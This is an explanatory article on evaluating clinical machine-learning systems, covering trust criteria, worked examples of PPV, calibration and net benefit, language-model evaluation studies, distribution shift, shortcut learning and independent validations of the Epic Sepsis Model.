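# Judging clinical machine-learning systems by trustworthiness, explainability, usability and fairness

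## The four criteria and the terms needed to apply them

A clinical machine-learning system is software that has learned from data and produces output meant to inform patient care. The term covers the trained model, the interface that shows clinicians its output, and the workflow around both. Hospitals use these systems to predict which patients will fall ill, read medical images and draft clinical text. Before relying on one, a hospital needs to judge it by four criteria: trustworthiness (whether its output is right often enough to act on), explainability (whether anyone can follow how the output arises), usability (whether staff can use it during their work) and fairness (whether it serves some groups of patients worse than others).

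Such software is already routine in the United States. ASTP (2025), the technology policy office of the federal health department, found that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI built into their electronic health record in 2024. It counted any statistical or machine-learning method that classifies individuals or gives them a risk score. Some of those models are used for billing or scheduling and do not inform anyone's treatment, so they are not clinical systems in the sense just given.

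### Three kinds of system

The Epic Sepsis Model uses a patient's health record to compute a score for the risk of sepsis, from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes. Sepsis is organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to a severe infection, and early treatment saves lives. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that a higher score means a higher risk but is not a probability, and that an alert appears once the score passes a level that each health system chooses. The maker, Epic Systems, released the second and current version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that Epic counted 731 hospitals using that version by August 2025.

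An image reader takes a scan as input instead of a record. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) describes one that sorts chest X-rays. The system writes the whole report for X-rays it classes as normal, and no radiologist looks at them. It forwards the rest to a physician.

A language-model assistant takes text and returns text, such as a summary of the record, an answer to a question, a draft note or a list of possible diagnoses. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reported a national survey in which 31.5% of US acute care hospitals had generative AI integrated with the health record in 2024. These assistants are more flexible than a risk score and harder to evaluate. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, point out that a fluent answer can contain unsupported statements, omit a critical alternative, or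 change with the wording of the question, and that it gives little indication of how certain the reader should be.

### The 2019 workshop and its definitions

On 12 July 2019, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) held a workshop on what it called machine intelligence in healthcare, attended by researchers, clinicians, patients, companies and federal agencies. NCATS, the NIH centre that hosted the workshop, gives the questions behind it on an archived page, *Machine Intelligence in Healthcare*: how can anyone trust an answer without understanding how the computer arrived at it, and what happens to the output if the data or the environment changes? In the workshop's white paper, *Machine intelligence in healthcare*, published in March 2020, Cutillo, Sharma and colleagues set out four criteria, one for each panel, and acknowledged that they overlap.

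They define trustworthiness as the ability to assess the validity and reliability of an output across varying inputs and environments. This means people can check that the output is correct and that it stays correct when the patients, the equipment or the hospital change. An accurate model therefore falls short of the definition if nobody outside the company that made it has been able to test it.

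Explainability is the ability to understand and evaluate a system's internal mechanism in human terms. Cutillo and colleagues distinguish explaining a system's internals from explaining how it operates, and hold that different users need different amounts of each. They do not think every system needs explaining. Doctors prescribe lithium without knowing its mechanism of action, because years of use have shown what it does. The example is slightly awkward, since lithium becomes toxic not far above the effective dose and doctors have to monitor blood levels. Machine-learning systems had no comparable history of use in 2020, so the workshop gave explanations more importance for the time being. By that reasoning, systems need less explanation as their record of tested performance grows.

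Usability is the extent to which a system helps people reach specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and "patient satisfaction" in more than one care setting. Patient satisfaction is an odd choice because the person using the system is usually a nurse or doctor, so user satisfaction is the more workable measure. Cutillo and colleagues also want a usable system to improve on usual care without adding to the burden on staff and patients.

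The fourth criterion is "transparency and fairness", although the white paper's title mentions only transparency. The definition is also mostly about transparency. It says that people who use, regulate or are affected by the system have a right to know and understand which aspects of the data could influence the output. The white paper addresses fairness through its discussion of bias. The two need to be separated because a model can be transparent but unfair, as it would be if a hospital published every detail of a model that works badly for one group of patients. A system is fair if its outputs, and the decisions based on them, do not systematically disadvantage a group of patients.

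For trustworthiness the white paper goes further than a definition and names four places in which to establish it:

- **The data.** Developers should be able to describe a dataset's composition, origin, representativeness and completeness. Most clinical models learn from records that staff kept for other purposes.
- **The system.** Other people should be able to reproduce its results, and it should withstand unusual or deliberately misleading inputs.
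- **The output.** Something other than the model, possibly a person, has to evaluate what it produces.
- **The workflow.** Monitoring continues after installation, with long-term outcomes fed back to those responsible.

A sepsis score can meet one criterion and fail another. For example, the records it relies on may be complete and the code may run as designed, but the alert may go to a nurse who has no authority to order treatment.

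### From four criteria to six principles

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025), the fullest later guideline, organises its criteria differently. It makes 30 recommendations, which 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on over two years and eight rounds of feedback and voting. Twenty-three of the recommendations fall under six principles whose initials spell FUTURE (fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability). The other seven are general and cover matters such as privacy and regulation.

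| Criterion in Cutillo and colleagues | Principle in Lekadir and colleagues | What the principle asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Robustness | Accuracy that holds up under variation in the input data, such as different scanners or operators |
| Trustworthiness | Universality | Tests on outside data or at several sites, then proof that the tool works at the local one |
| Trustworthiness | Traceability | Documentation, quality control of inputs and outputs, usage logs, periodic audits, named people in charge |
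| Explainability | Explainability | Agreement with users on whether they need explanations, then tests of the explanations |
| Usability | Usability | Defined users and purpose, training, human oversight, evidence of clinical benefit and safety |
| Transparency and fairness | Fairness | Early identification of likely biases, data on patients' attributes, measurement and correction |

Robustness, universality and traceability together cover what the white paper included under trustworthiness. "Varying inputs" became robustness, "varying environments" became universality, and the monitoring of outputs and workflow became traceability. The split is useful because different people do the work. A developer can test robustness before selling the tool, but only the hospital can show that it performs well on the hospital's own patients, and someone has to keep auditing it for as long as it is in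 use. The guideline's ratings reflect this, with evidence of local validity "recommended" for a research prototype and "highly recommended" for a tool in clinical use.

The white paper and the guideline use two words differently. In the white paper, trustworthiness is one of four criteria, while the guideline calls a tool trustworthy when it satisfies all six principles. The guideline also groups transparency with explainability, whereas the white paper paired it with fairness. A hospital therefore learns little from a vendor's statement that a product is trustworthy or transparent until the vendor says which meaning it intends.

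Lekadir and colleagues report that the experts disagreed about whether to evaluate tools at many centres or locally. The experts also dropped a proposal for third parties to conduct the clinical evaluations, because they judged it impractical at scale, especially where resources are short. Final disagreement on the consensus recommendations was below 5%. This shows that the experts found the list acceptable, but it is not evidence that tools built according to the list are better for patients.

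### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of the user, and it may not match whether the system is trustworthy. *The unmet promise of trustworthy AI in healthcare* (Bürger, Amann and colleagues, 2024) describes the two possible errors as trusting a system that does not deserve it and withholding trust from one that does. Either error can hurt a patient, so more trust is not a goal in itself, though much of the guidance literature treats it as one.

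Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, measured both errors in a small experiment. They showed 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 fictional cases each, with a recommendation from a language model that was correct in 10 cases and deliberately wrong in 11. The participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones, although they rated their trust in the wrong ones about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale. The percentages will not carry over to a ward, because no hospital would buy a tool that is wrong in more than half of cases and the participants were an online panel with no patient in front of them. The gap between the trust they reported and the decisions they made is more likely to hold in practice, and it counts against using satisfaction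 surveys as evidence that clinicians rely on a system appropriately.

Patients may also trust AI too much. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants who did not know the source of a medical answer rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as answers from doctors. Users can also trust a system too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, cites studies in which trust collapsed after users saw the system make a mistake, even though its performance had stayed within the expected range.

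Sources disagree about whether trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Advocating for trust in and trustworthy AI to transform evidence synthesis* treats it as an intrinsic property of the software. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*, Goisauf, Cano Abadía and colleagues conclude from an expert workshop that it is a relational process, involving the people and institutions around a tool as much as the tool itself. They have a point, because the same score can be safe in a hospital that monitors it and dangerous in one that does not. But a relationship is hard to test. Bürger and colleagues think the field lacks an operational definition, one that specifies how to observe or measure trustworthiness. The white paper's definition is partly operational, since it requires validity and reliability across inputs and settings but does not specify which tests to run or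 what counts as passing.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

Most of those tests start from a two-by-two table. Suppose a hospital runs a risk score on 10,000 patients, of whom 300 (3%) have or develop the condition. The hospital picks a decision threshold, the score at which the system alerts, and afterwards counts the patients above and below it.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
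|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 970 | 1,150 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 8,730 | 8,850 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags (180 of 300, or 60%). Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the system does not flag (8,730 of 9,700, or 90%). Both are calculated down the columns of the table. Positive predictive value (PPV) is calculated along the top row and is the share of flagged patients who have or develop the condition (180 of 1,150, or 16%), so roughly five in six alerts are false. A clinician who receives an alert needs the PPV because at that moment she knows only that the system has flagged the patient.

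Now keep the sensitivity and specificity and move the score to a hospital where 7% of patients have the condition. Of 700 such patients the system flags 420. Of the 9,300 others it flags 930. The PPV is 420 of 1,350, or 31%, nearly double, and nothing about the model has changed. With prevalence standing for the share of patients who have the condition, the general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

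When a condition is rare, the second term in the brackets dominates, because even a small error rate among the many healthy patients produces more false alerts than there are sick patients.

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but misses more patients, and lowering it does the reverse. The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The chest X-ray reader that Starke and colleagues describe had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4% in a test on about 10,000 Finnish films. An alarm with that specificity would raise far too many false alerts. For a system that signs off normal films without a radiologist, the setting makes sense, because it misses almost no disease and still spares radiologists more than a third of the normal films. The table describes only one threshold at a time, so evaluators add measures such as AUROC (how well the score ranks patients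 across all thresholds), calibration (whether predicted risks match observed frequencies) and net benefit (true alerts minus false ones, weighted by harm). A language-model assistant has no score to set a threshold on, and someone must judge each of its answers right or wrong before the results can be counted.

The example of the two hospitals simplifies by holding sensitivity and specificity fixed while prevalence changes. In real hospitals, all three tend to change together. Wong and colleagues set the threshold of the Epic model at each of four US health systems so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases. Sepsis occurred in 4.1% of the hospital stays they analysed at the University of Michigan and 1.8% at MetroHealth in Cleveland, so with equal specificity the PPV would have been higher in Michigan. It was lower, 13% against 20%, because specificity was 83% in Michigan and 96% in Cleveland.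 Tuttle and colleagues found the same pattern between age groups within one Boston-area hospital system, using a single threshold of 25. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%), yet the PPV was 14% in the older group and 23% in the younger. Specificity was only 68% in the older group, against 99% in the younger, presumably because many older patients without sepsis are ill in ways that raise the score.

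## Measuring whether a model's output is valid

A full evaluation of a risk model covers discrimination (how well the model ranks patients), calibration, and clinical utility (whether acting on the model leads to better decisions than ignoring it). Researchers have proposed a confusing number of measures. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) compared 32 of them in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* and recommended only a few. The 2025 version in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, gives the same advice.

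The worked example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is cancerous before surgery. Surgeons can use the estimate to choose between an advanced operation, which suits cancer, and a conservative one. ADNEX's developers built it on data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. The test data come from 894 women recruited later, of whom 434 (49%) had cancer.

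### Discrimination

AUROC compares every woman with cancer to every woman without it. It is the share of these pairs in which the model gave the woman with cancer the higher probability of cancer, with a tie counting as half. The ADNEX data contain 434 × 460 = 199,640 pairs, and the model ordered 91% of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.91. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1.

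AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, not their size. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged. A woman with a 90% risk of cancer would then get an estimate of 0.9%, and a surgeon who believed it would choose the conservative operation. No AUROC threshold can establish that a model is useful either, because the measure doesn't account for how much harm each kind of mistake does.

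Some researchers also object to AUROC because a model for a rare condition can score highly on it and still produce mostly false alerts. They prefer the area under a curve that plots PPV against sensitivity. Van Calster and colleagues reject this alternative because it changes with prevalence and ignores patients the model correctly does not flag. A hospital does need to know how often alerts are false, but the PPV at its own threshold shows this more directly than either area does.

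### Calibration

If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 women a 20% risk, about 20 of them have cancer. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before.

Mean calibration requires the average predicted risk to match the overall frequency of the condition. ADNEX's predicted risks added up to about 353 cancers, but 434 women had cancer, 1.23 times as many, so the model underestimated the risk in these women on average.

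Weak calibration also requires the probabilities to have the right spread. To check this, the evaluator fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the log odds of the predicted risk. The slope should ideally be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, which often happens when a model has overfitted its training data. ADNEX's slope was 0.93, with a confidence interval that included 1, so its spread was about right.

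Moderate calibration requires predicted risk to match the observed event rate at every level of predicted risk. A model's predictions can be right on average and have the right overall spread but still overestimate risk in one range and underestimate it in another.

A model is strongly calibrated if its estimated risks match the observed rates for every combination of the characteristics it uses. An estimate of 20% would have to be as correct for a 40-year-old with a small tumour as for a 70-year-old with a large one. Van Calster and colleagues consider this unachievable in practice. Evaluators can partly test for it by checking calibration within groups, for example in women before and after the menopause.

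A calibration plot assesses calibration at the moderate level. The horizontal axis gives the predicted risk and the vertical axis gives the proportion of patients who had the condition, so a perfect model follows the diagonal. The condition was more common than predicted where the curve runs above the diagonal, and less common where it runs below. ADNEX's curve lies almost entirely above the diagonal. Some evaluators sort patients into five or ten groups and plot one point for each, but a group can mix patients with very different risks, so Van Calster and colleagues prefer a smoothed curve with confidence intervals. They also prefer the plot to any single number. For example, the average gap between ADNEX's predictions and the smoothed observations was about nine percentage points, but that average doesn't show whether the predictions were too high or too low.

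A model can rank patients by risk well and still be badly calibrated. In *Beyond AUC*, a guide for cancer doctors, Wang, Dou and colleagues (2026) cite colorectal cancer models that had acceptable discrimination but needed recalibrating for each country before they could be used to estimate an individual patient's risk. Many studies do not report calibration. In *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, Yapıcı (2026) could confirm a calibration check in only 27 of 172 studies. The true number may be higher, and some of the other studies tested tools such as implant recognisers, for which calibration matters less than for risk prediction. The Epic sepsis score is not a probability, so a hospital cannot compare it directly with observed frequencies, but the hospital can tabulate how many patients at each score later developed sepsis.

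### Net benefit

The weight that net benefit puts on false positives follows from the decision threshold. Let B be the benefit of giving the advanced operation to a woman who has cancer, compared with not giving it, and let H be the harm of giving it to a woman who does not. For a woman whose probability of cancer is p, the expected gain from the advanced operation is pB − (1 − p)H. The decision threshold t is the probability at which the two terms are equal:

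tB = (1 − t)H, and therefore H/B = t/(1 − t)

Choosing a threshold therefore fixes the relative weight of the two mistakes, even if the person choosing it doesn't realise this. At a threshold of 10%, H/B is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, so the surgeon is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary advanced operation and will accept up to nine false positives for each true positive.

Over n patients, the total gain from using the model is TP × B − FP × H, where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. Dividing by B and by n gives:

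Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

At the 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer and 164 did not. It missed 20 cancers. Its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9, or 0.443. A model has to do better than policies that need no model. Giving nobody the advanced operation has a net benefit of 0. Giving it to everyone produces 434 true positives and 460 false positives, for a net benefit of 0.428.

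ADNEX's advantage of 0.014 over operating on everyone is easier to judge as a number of patients. Compared with that policy, using ADNEX would spare 296 women an unnecessary advanced operation but miss 20 cancers. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, the 20 missed cancers offset 180 of the operations avoided. That leaves a net reduction of 116 unnecessary operations, or 13 per 100 women.

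People can reasonably disagree about the nine-to-one ratio. The researchers consulted clinicians in several countries, who accepted thresholds from 5% (19 false positives per true positive) to 40% (three false positives for every two true ones). Evaluators therefore draw a decision curve, which plots net benefit across the range of reasonable thresholds. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both simple policies throughout that range.

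Net benefit also detects the error that AUROC misses. If every probability were divided by 100, no woman would reach the 10% threshold, so the model would flag nobody. Its net benefit would fall to 0, while its AUROC would stay at 0.91.

### Why accuracy and F1 can be higher for a worse model

A measure is proper if, on average, no model can get a better result than one that uses the true probabilities. Accuracy, the share of patients the model classifies correctly, is not proper for most of the thresholds doctors would use. Neither is F1, which combines PPV and sensitivity as 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN), where FN is the number of missed cases.

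Van Calster and colleagues demonstrated the problem by recalibrating ADNEX, which raised its probabilities to fit the 894 women.

| ADNEX at a 10% threshold | Original | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer flagged | 414 | 427 |
| Women without cancer flagged | 164 | 269 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 69% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

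The Brier score, a proper measure, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for cancer, 0 for none). It improved, as it should when the probabilities become more correct, although fitting and testing on the same women makes the result look better than it is. Accuracy and F1 got worse. The recalibrated model found 13 more cancers but also produced 105 more false positives, which lowered accuracy because accuracy counts every mistake equally. If finding one cancer is worth nine false positives, the change is a slight improvement, since 13 cancers are worth 117 false positives.

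A simulation in the same paper produced a more extreme case. The researchers generated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 patients, about 30% of whom had the condition, and again used a threshold of 10%. They knew each patient's true probability of having the condition, and using these probabilities gave an accuracy of 41%. A distorted version, which shrank every probability below 50% to a tenth of its value and pushed the rest towards 100%, reached 74%. Its accuracy was higher because it flagged few people, but it missed about two-thirds of the patients with the condition. Its net benefit was 0.096, compared with 0.231 for the true probabilities and roughly 0.227 for treating everybody. Several distorted versions also had a higher F1 than the true probabilities.

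Besides properness, Van Calster and colleagues want a measure either to stay purely statistical or to weigh the costs of mistakes correctly. Seventeen of the 32 measures meet both conditions, fourteen meet one, and F1 meets neither. Sensitivity, specificity and PPV are improper on their own, so the paper treats them as optional description, with sensitivity and specificity reported together and PPV alongside its counterpart for unflagged patients. It recommends that every report include four things:

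- the AUROC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted probabilities, drawn separately for patients with and without the condition

The last of these shows how much the two groups overlap. In the ADNEX data, most benign tumours had very low probabilities, while the cancers were spread more widely across moderate and high probabilities.

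A model with good discrimination and calibration can still harm patients once doctors act on its predictions, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will do badly whatever treatment they get, so doctors withhold treatment and the patients die. The predictions then look accurate, even if treatment would have saved some of those patients. Detecting this harm requires comparing patients' outcomes with and without the model, preferably in a trial.

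### Free text from language models

Language-model assistants usually don't give a probability with their answers, so evaluators compare the answers with a known diagnosis, grade them against written criteria, or check whether they stay the same when someone repeats or rewords the question.

In a 2026 study in *Science*, Brodeur and colleagues compared diagnoses from o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, with the known diagnoses in 143 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of cases and put it first in 52%. Counting near misses raised the figure to 97.9%. The same answers can therefore score 52%, 78% or 98% depending on the scoring rule, so a buyer needs to know which rule a vendor used. A model may also have seen published cases in training. The study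 also used the charts of 76 patients at a Boston emergency department, M3 Global Research reports, and the model is much less likely to have seen those.

Many questions have no single correct answer, so evaluators use a rubric, a list of criteria such as "advises the patient to seek emergency care". In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, clinicians wrote the criteria for 5,000 health conversations, and a second language model checks which criteria each answer meets.

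The grades depend on judgements that doctors often disagree about. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two doctors had judged whether an answer met a criterion. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of them. HealthBench's grading model agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another. This is reassuring about the model as a grader, but less so about the grades, because the doctors themselves often disagreed. The doctor's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades, so strict or lenient individuals were not the main cause. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a question was ambiguous or lacked context, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer test questions would probably reduce disagreement a little, though missing information explained only about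 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Automated graders can agree reasonably well with physicians. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, compared its grader with two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions. The agreement scores were 0.84 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect. The score averages F1 over met and unmet criteria, so it counts both kinds of correct decision, unlike plain F1.

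A grader can apply a rubric perfectly and still miss a dangerous error that the rubric does not mention. Farrow, Li and colleagues tested this in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026). They took answers from OpenAI's o3 model, had another model insert one clinical mistake into a copy of each, and graded both versions with the same rubric. The 13 types of mistake included wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented evidence. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the mistake could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

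Most often, the planted mistake did not change the score at all. Farrow and colleagues summarised the results with a paired version of AUROC, which compares each answer with its damaged copy. It was 0.60 on a sample of 500 HealthBench questions and close to 0.5, or chance, on HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question compared with HealthBench's eleven. In one example, a hundredfold overdose left the score essentially unchanged. Reviewers agreed unanimously that dosage errors mattered, but the rubrics were especially poor at catching them because nobody writing a rubric can list every possible wrong number.

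These results show that a high score is weak evidence that an answer is safe. They do not show how often a high-scoring answer is wrong, because planted mistakes may differ from the ones that models make by themselves. Farrow and colleagues also searched for outside evidence on each claim in 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties. This check caught roughly 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. No one had verified the originals, so some of those flags may have been correct.

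Stability is the easiest property for a hospital to test, because testing it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* of language models defines repeatability as agreement between outputs under identical conditions, and reproducibility as agreement when specified conditions change, such as the user. Outputs can vary even under identical conditions because these models choose each word partly at random. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a systematic review, cites a study of 362 breast cancer patients in which only 32% of ChatGPT's answers were fully consistent when researchers repeated the same query. In another study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time on head and neck cancer cases. The patients and tasks differed, so the models alone do not explain the difference in consistency.

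Average scores can hide this kind of instability. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, a study in knee replacement, ran the same model three times. Overall performance was similar across runs, but any two runs disagreed on 14 to 20 of 408 classifications.

Rewording the input is a harder test of validity. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) changed the patient's gender or the tone of the message while keeping the clinical facts the same, then compared 226,191 model responses with 7,356 judgements by physicians. The models' advice on self-care, clinic visits and use of medical resources changed more than the physicians' did. The models also recommended too much care, and did so more after the changes. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) tested 16 open models on rewordings that preserved the meaning, and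 those specialised for medicine were not reliably more consistent than general ones. The models' confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right, so it is little help to a clinician deciding which answers to check.

In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), physicians' recommendations for the same patients varied more than the models' did in every scenario. This is compatible with the triage result, because disagreement between doctors is different from advice that changes when only the wording does.

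A model can also give the same wrong answer consistently. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) found that consistency and accuracy were independent in the small models it tested. If a patient has pneumonia and the model names another disease however the question is worded, a doctor who asks again to check the answer will become more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

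## Why a valid model can fail in another hospital or at a later date

A validation study measures how well a model performs on the patients in that study. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women, but a hospital that adopts it will use it on other women, examined by other doctors in a later year. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The difference may be in the patients, the rate of disease, how staff measure and record data, or how they treat patients. Moving a model to another hospital usually involves several of these differences at once, but each causes its own kind of error.

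### Kinds of distribution shift

Patients at the new hospital may be older, sicker or more similar to one another than the patients the model learned from. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease. The median AUROC was 0.76 in the developers' own data and 0.64 in new data. About a third of the drop seems to have come from the new patients being more alike, probably because they had taken part in clinical trials, which often admit a narrower range of people. Similar patients get similar predicted risks, so they are harder to rank even if everything the model learned about the disease still holds.

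A different rate of disease mainly harms calibration. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. Suppose a model learned only from the cancer centres, and that women with cancer look the same in both places, as do women without it. Its predictions at the other centres then need this correction:

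correct odds = predicted odds × (odds of disease in the new setting ÷ odds of disease in the old one)

A predicted risk of 20% is odds of 0.25. The ratio in brackets is (0.10/0.90) ÷ (0.26/0.74), or about 0.32, so the correct odds are 0.079 and the correct risk is about 7%. A surgeon with a 10% threshold would choose the advanced operation for a woman whose correct risk is below it. The AUROC would not show this error, because the ranking stays the same.

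A model can fail in a new hospital because a predictor is measured differently there, which is easy to overlook. Van Calster and colleagues describe 2,407 women with ovarian tumours whose doctors recorded whether the women used hormonal therapy. The share recorded as using it ranged from roughly 0 to 20%, depending on the doctor. A later survey showed that some doctors had asked more thoroughly than others and that they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. More careful measurement at the new hospital can even make predictions worse, because a model trained on unreliable readings gives them little weight and continues to do so where the readings are precise.

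The definition of the outcome can differ too. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. Under Sepsis-3, the definition most researchers use, sepsis occurred in 2.9% of visits, and version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model had an AUROC of 0.89. The figures were 1.2% and 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, and 2.0% and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance. The model's scores were the same in all three cases, so a hospital could report better or worse performance just by changing its definition of sepsis.

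Many models use treatments as inputs, so they can fail where doctors treat patients differently. Version 1 of the Epic model used antibiotics as a predictor. An antibiotic order is a strong warning sign at a hospital where doctors give antibiotics only when they strongly suspect sepsis, but a much weaker one at a hospital that gives them to most patients with a fever. Prescribing habits also differ enough between hospitals to affect models that predict antibiotic resistance, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Bioengineering Approaches for Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction*.

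### Shortcut learning

A model learns whatever predicts the label in its training data, including cues that have nothing to do with the disease. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Two studies of chest X-rays made the problem widely known. In 2018, Zech and colleagues found that a neural network could tell which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than others, so recognising the hospital helped a model predict pneumonia. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues showed that systems for detecting COVID-19 relied partly on cues such as text markers on the X-rays, and did worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

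An experiment with hip X-rays, also described by Van Calster and colleagues, shows how much of a model's performance can come from such cues. A model for detecting fractures had an AUROC of 0.78 on its test images. When the researchers compared patients with and without a fracture who were similar in age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, the AUROC dropped to 0.67. This drop does not necessarily indicate a fault in the model, since age and recent falls affect the risk of a fracture. But when the researchers also matched patients on the scanner and on how urgently the doctor had ordered the image, the AUROC dropped to 0.52, close to guessing.

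The shortcut a model learns is sometimes a sign of treatment. In one widely used set of images, 80% of patients with a pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse) already had a chest tube to treat it. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* warns that a model trained on these images may detect the tube instead of the pneumothorax and raise false alarms for patients who have other devices in the chest. It might also miss untreated patients, who most need the alert.

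Testing on held-back images from the same hospital will not expose a shortcut, because those images contain the same cue. This is one reason models tend to do worse on external data. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a systematic review of deep learning models in which most did worse on external data, and almost a quarter of the studies reported a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

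### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

A model that uses health records can rely on a doctor's own suspicion as a cue. Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018 and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The first large independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model generated alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

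In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blames the labels. He says Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it.

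The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study that tested this explanation in 77,000 adults at the same hospital. When the researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model seemed accurate mainly because its scores reflected tests and treatments that doctors had ordered for patients they were already worried about.

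Performance also varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes a study of nine hospitals where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was lowest at the two hospitals with the most sepsis, where about 12% of patients had it. The model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other illness in very sick people.

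At two public emergency departments in Houston in 2023, Epic's sepsis alert identified only 14.7% of the patients who developed sepsis within the six-hour window that Epic recommends. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) calculated a median warning time of zero minutes in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

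### Version 2 at four US health systems

Version 2 is a different type of model, an ensemble of decision trees, and hospitals can fine-tune it by adjusting its parameters to their own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. All four had fine-tuned the model and were using it to alert staff. The researchers used the Sepsis-3 definition everywhere, ignored scores produced after a patient had met it, and set the score threshold for each health system so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

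| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits and stays | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
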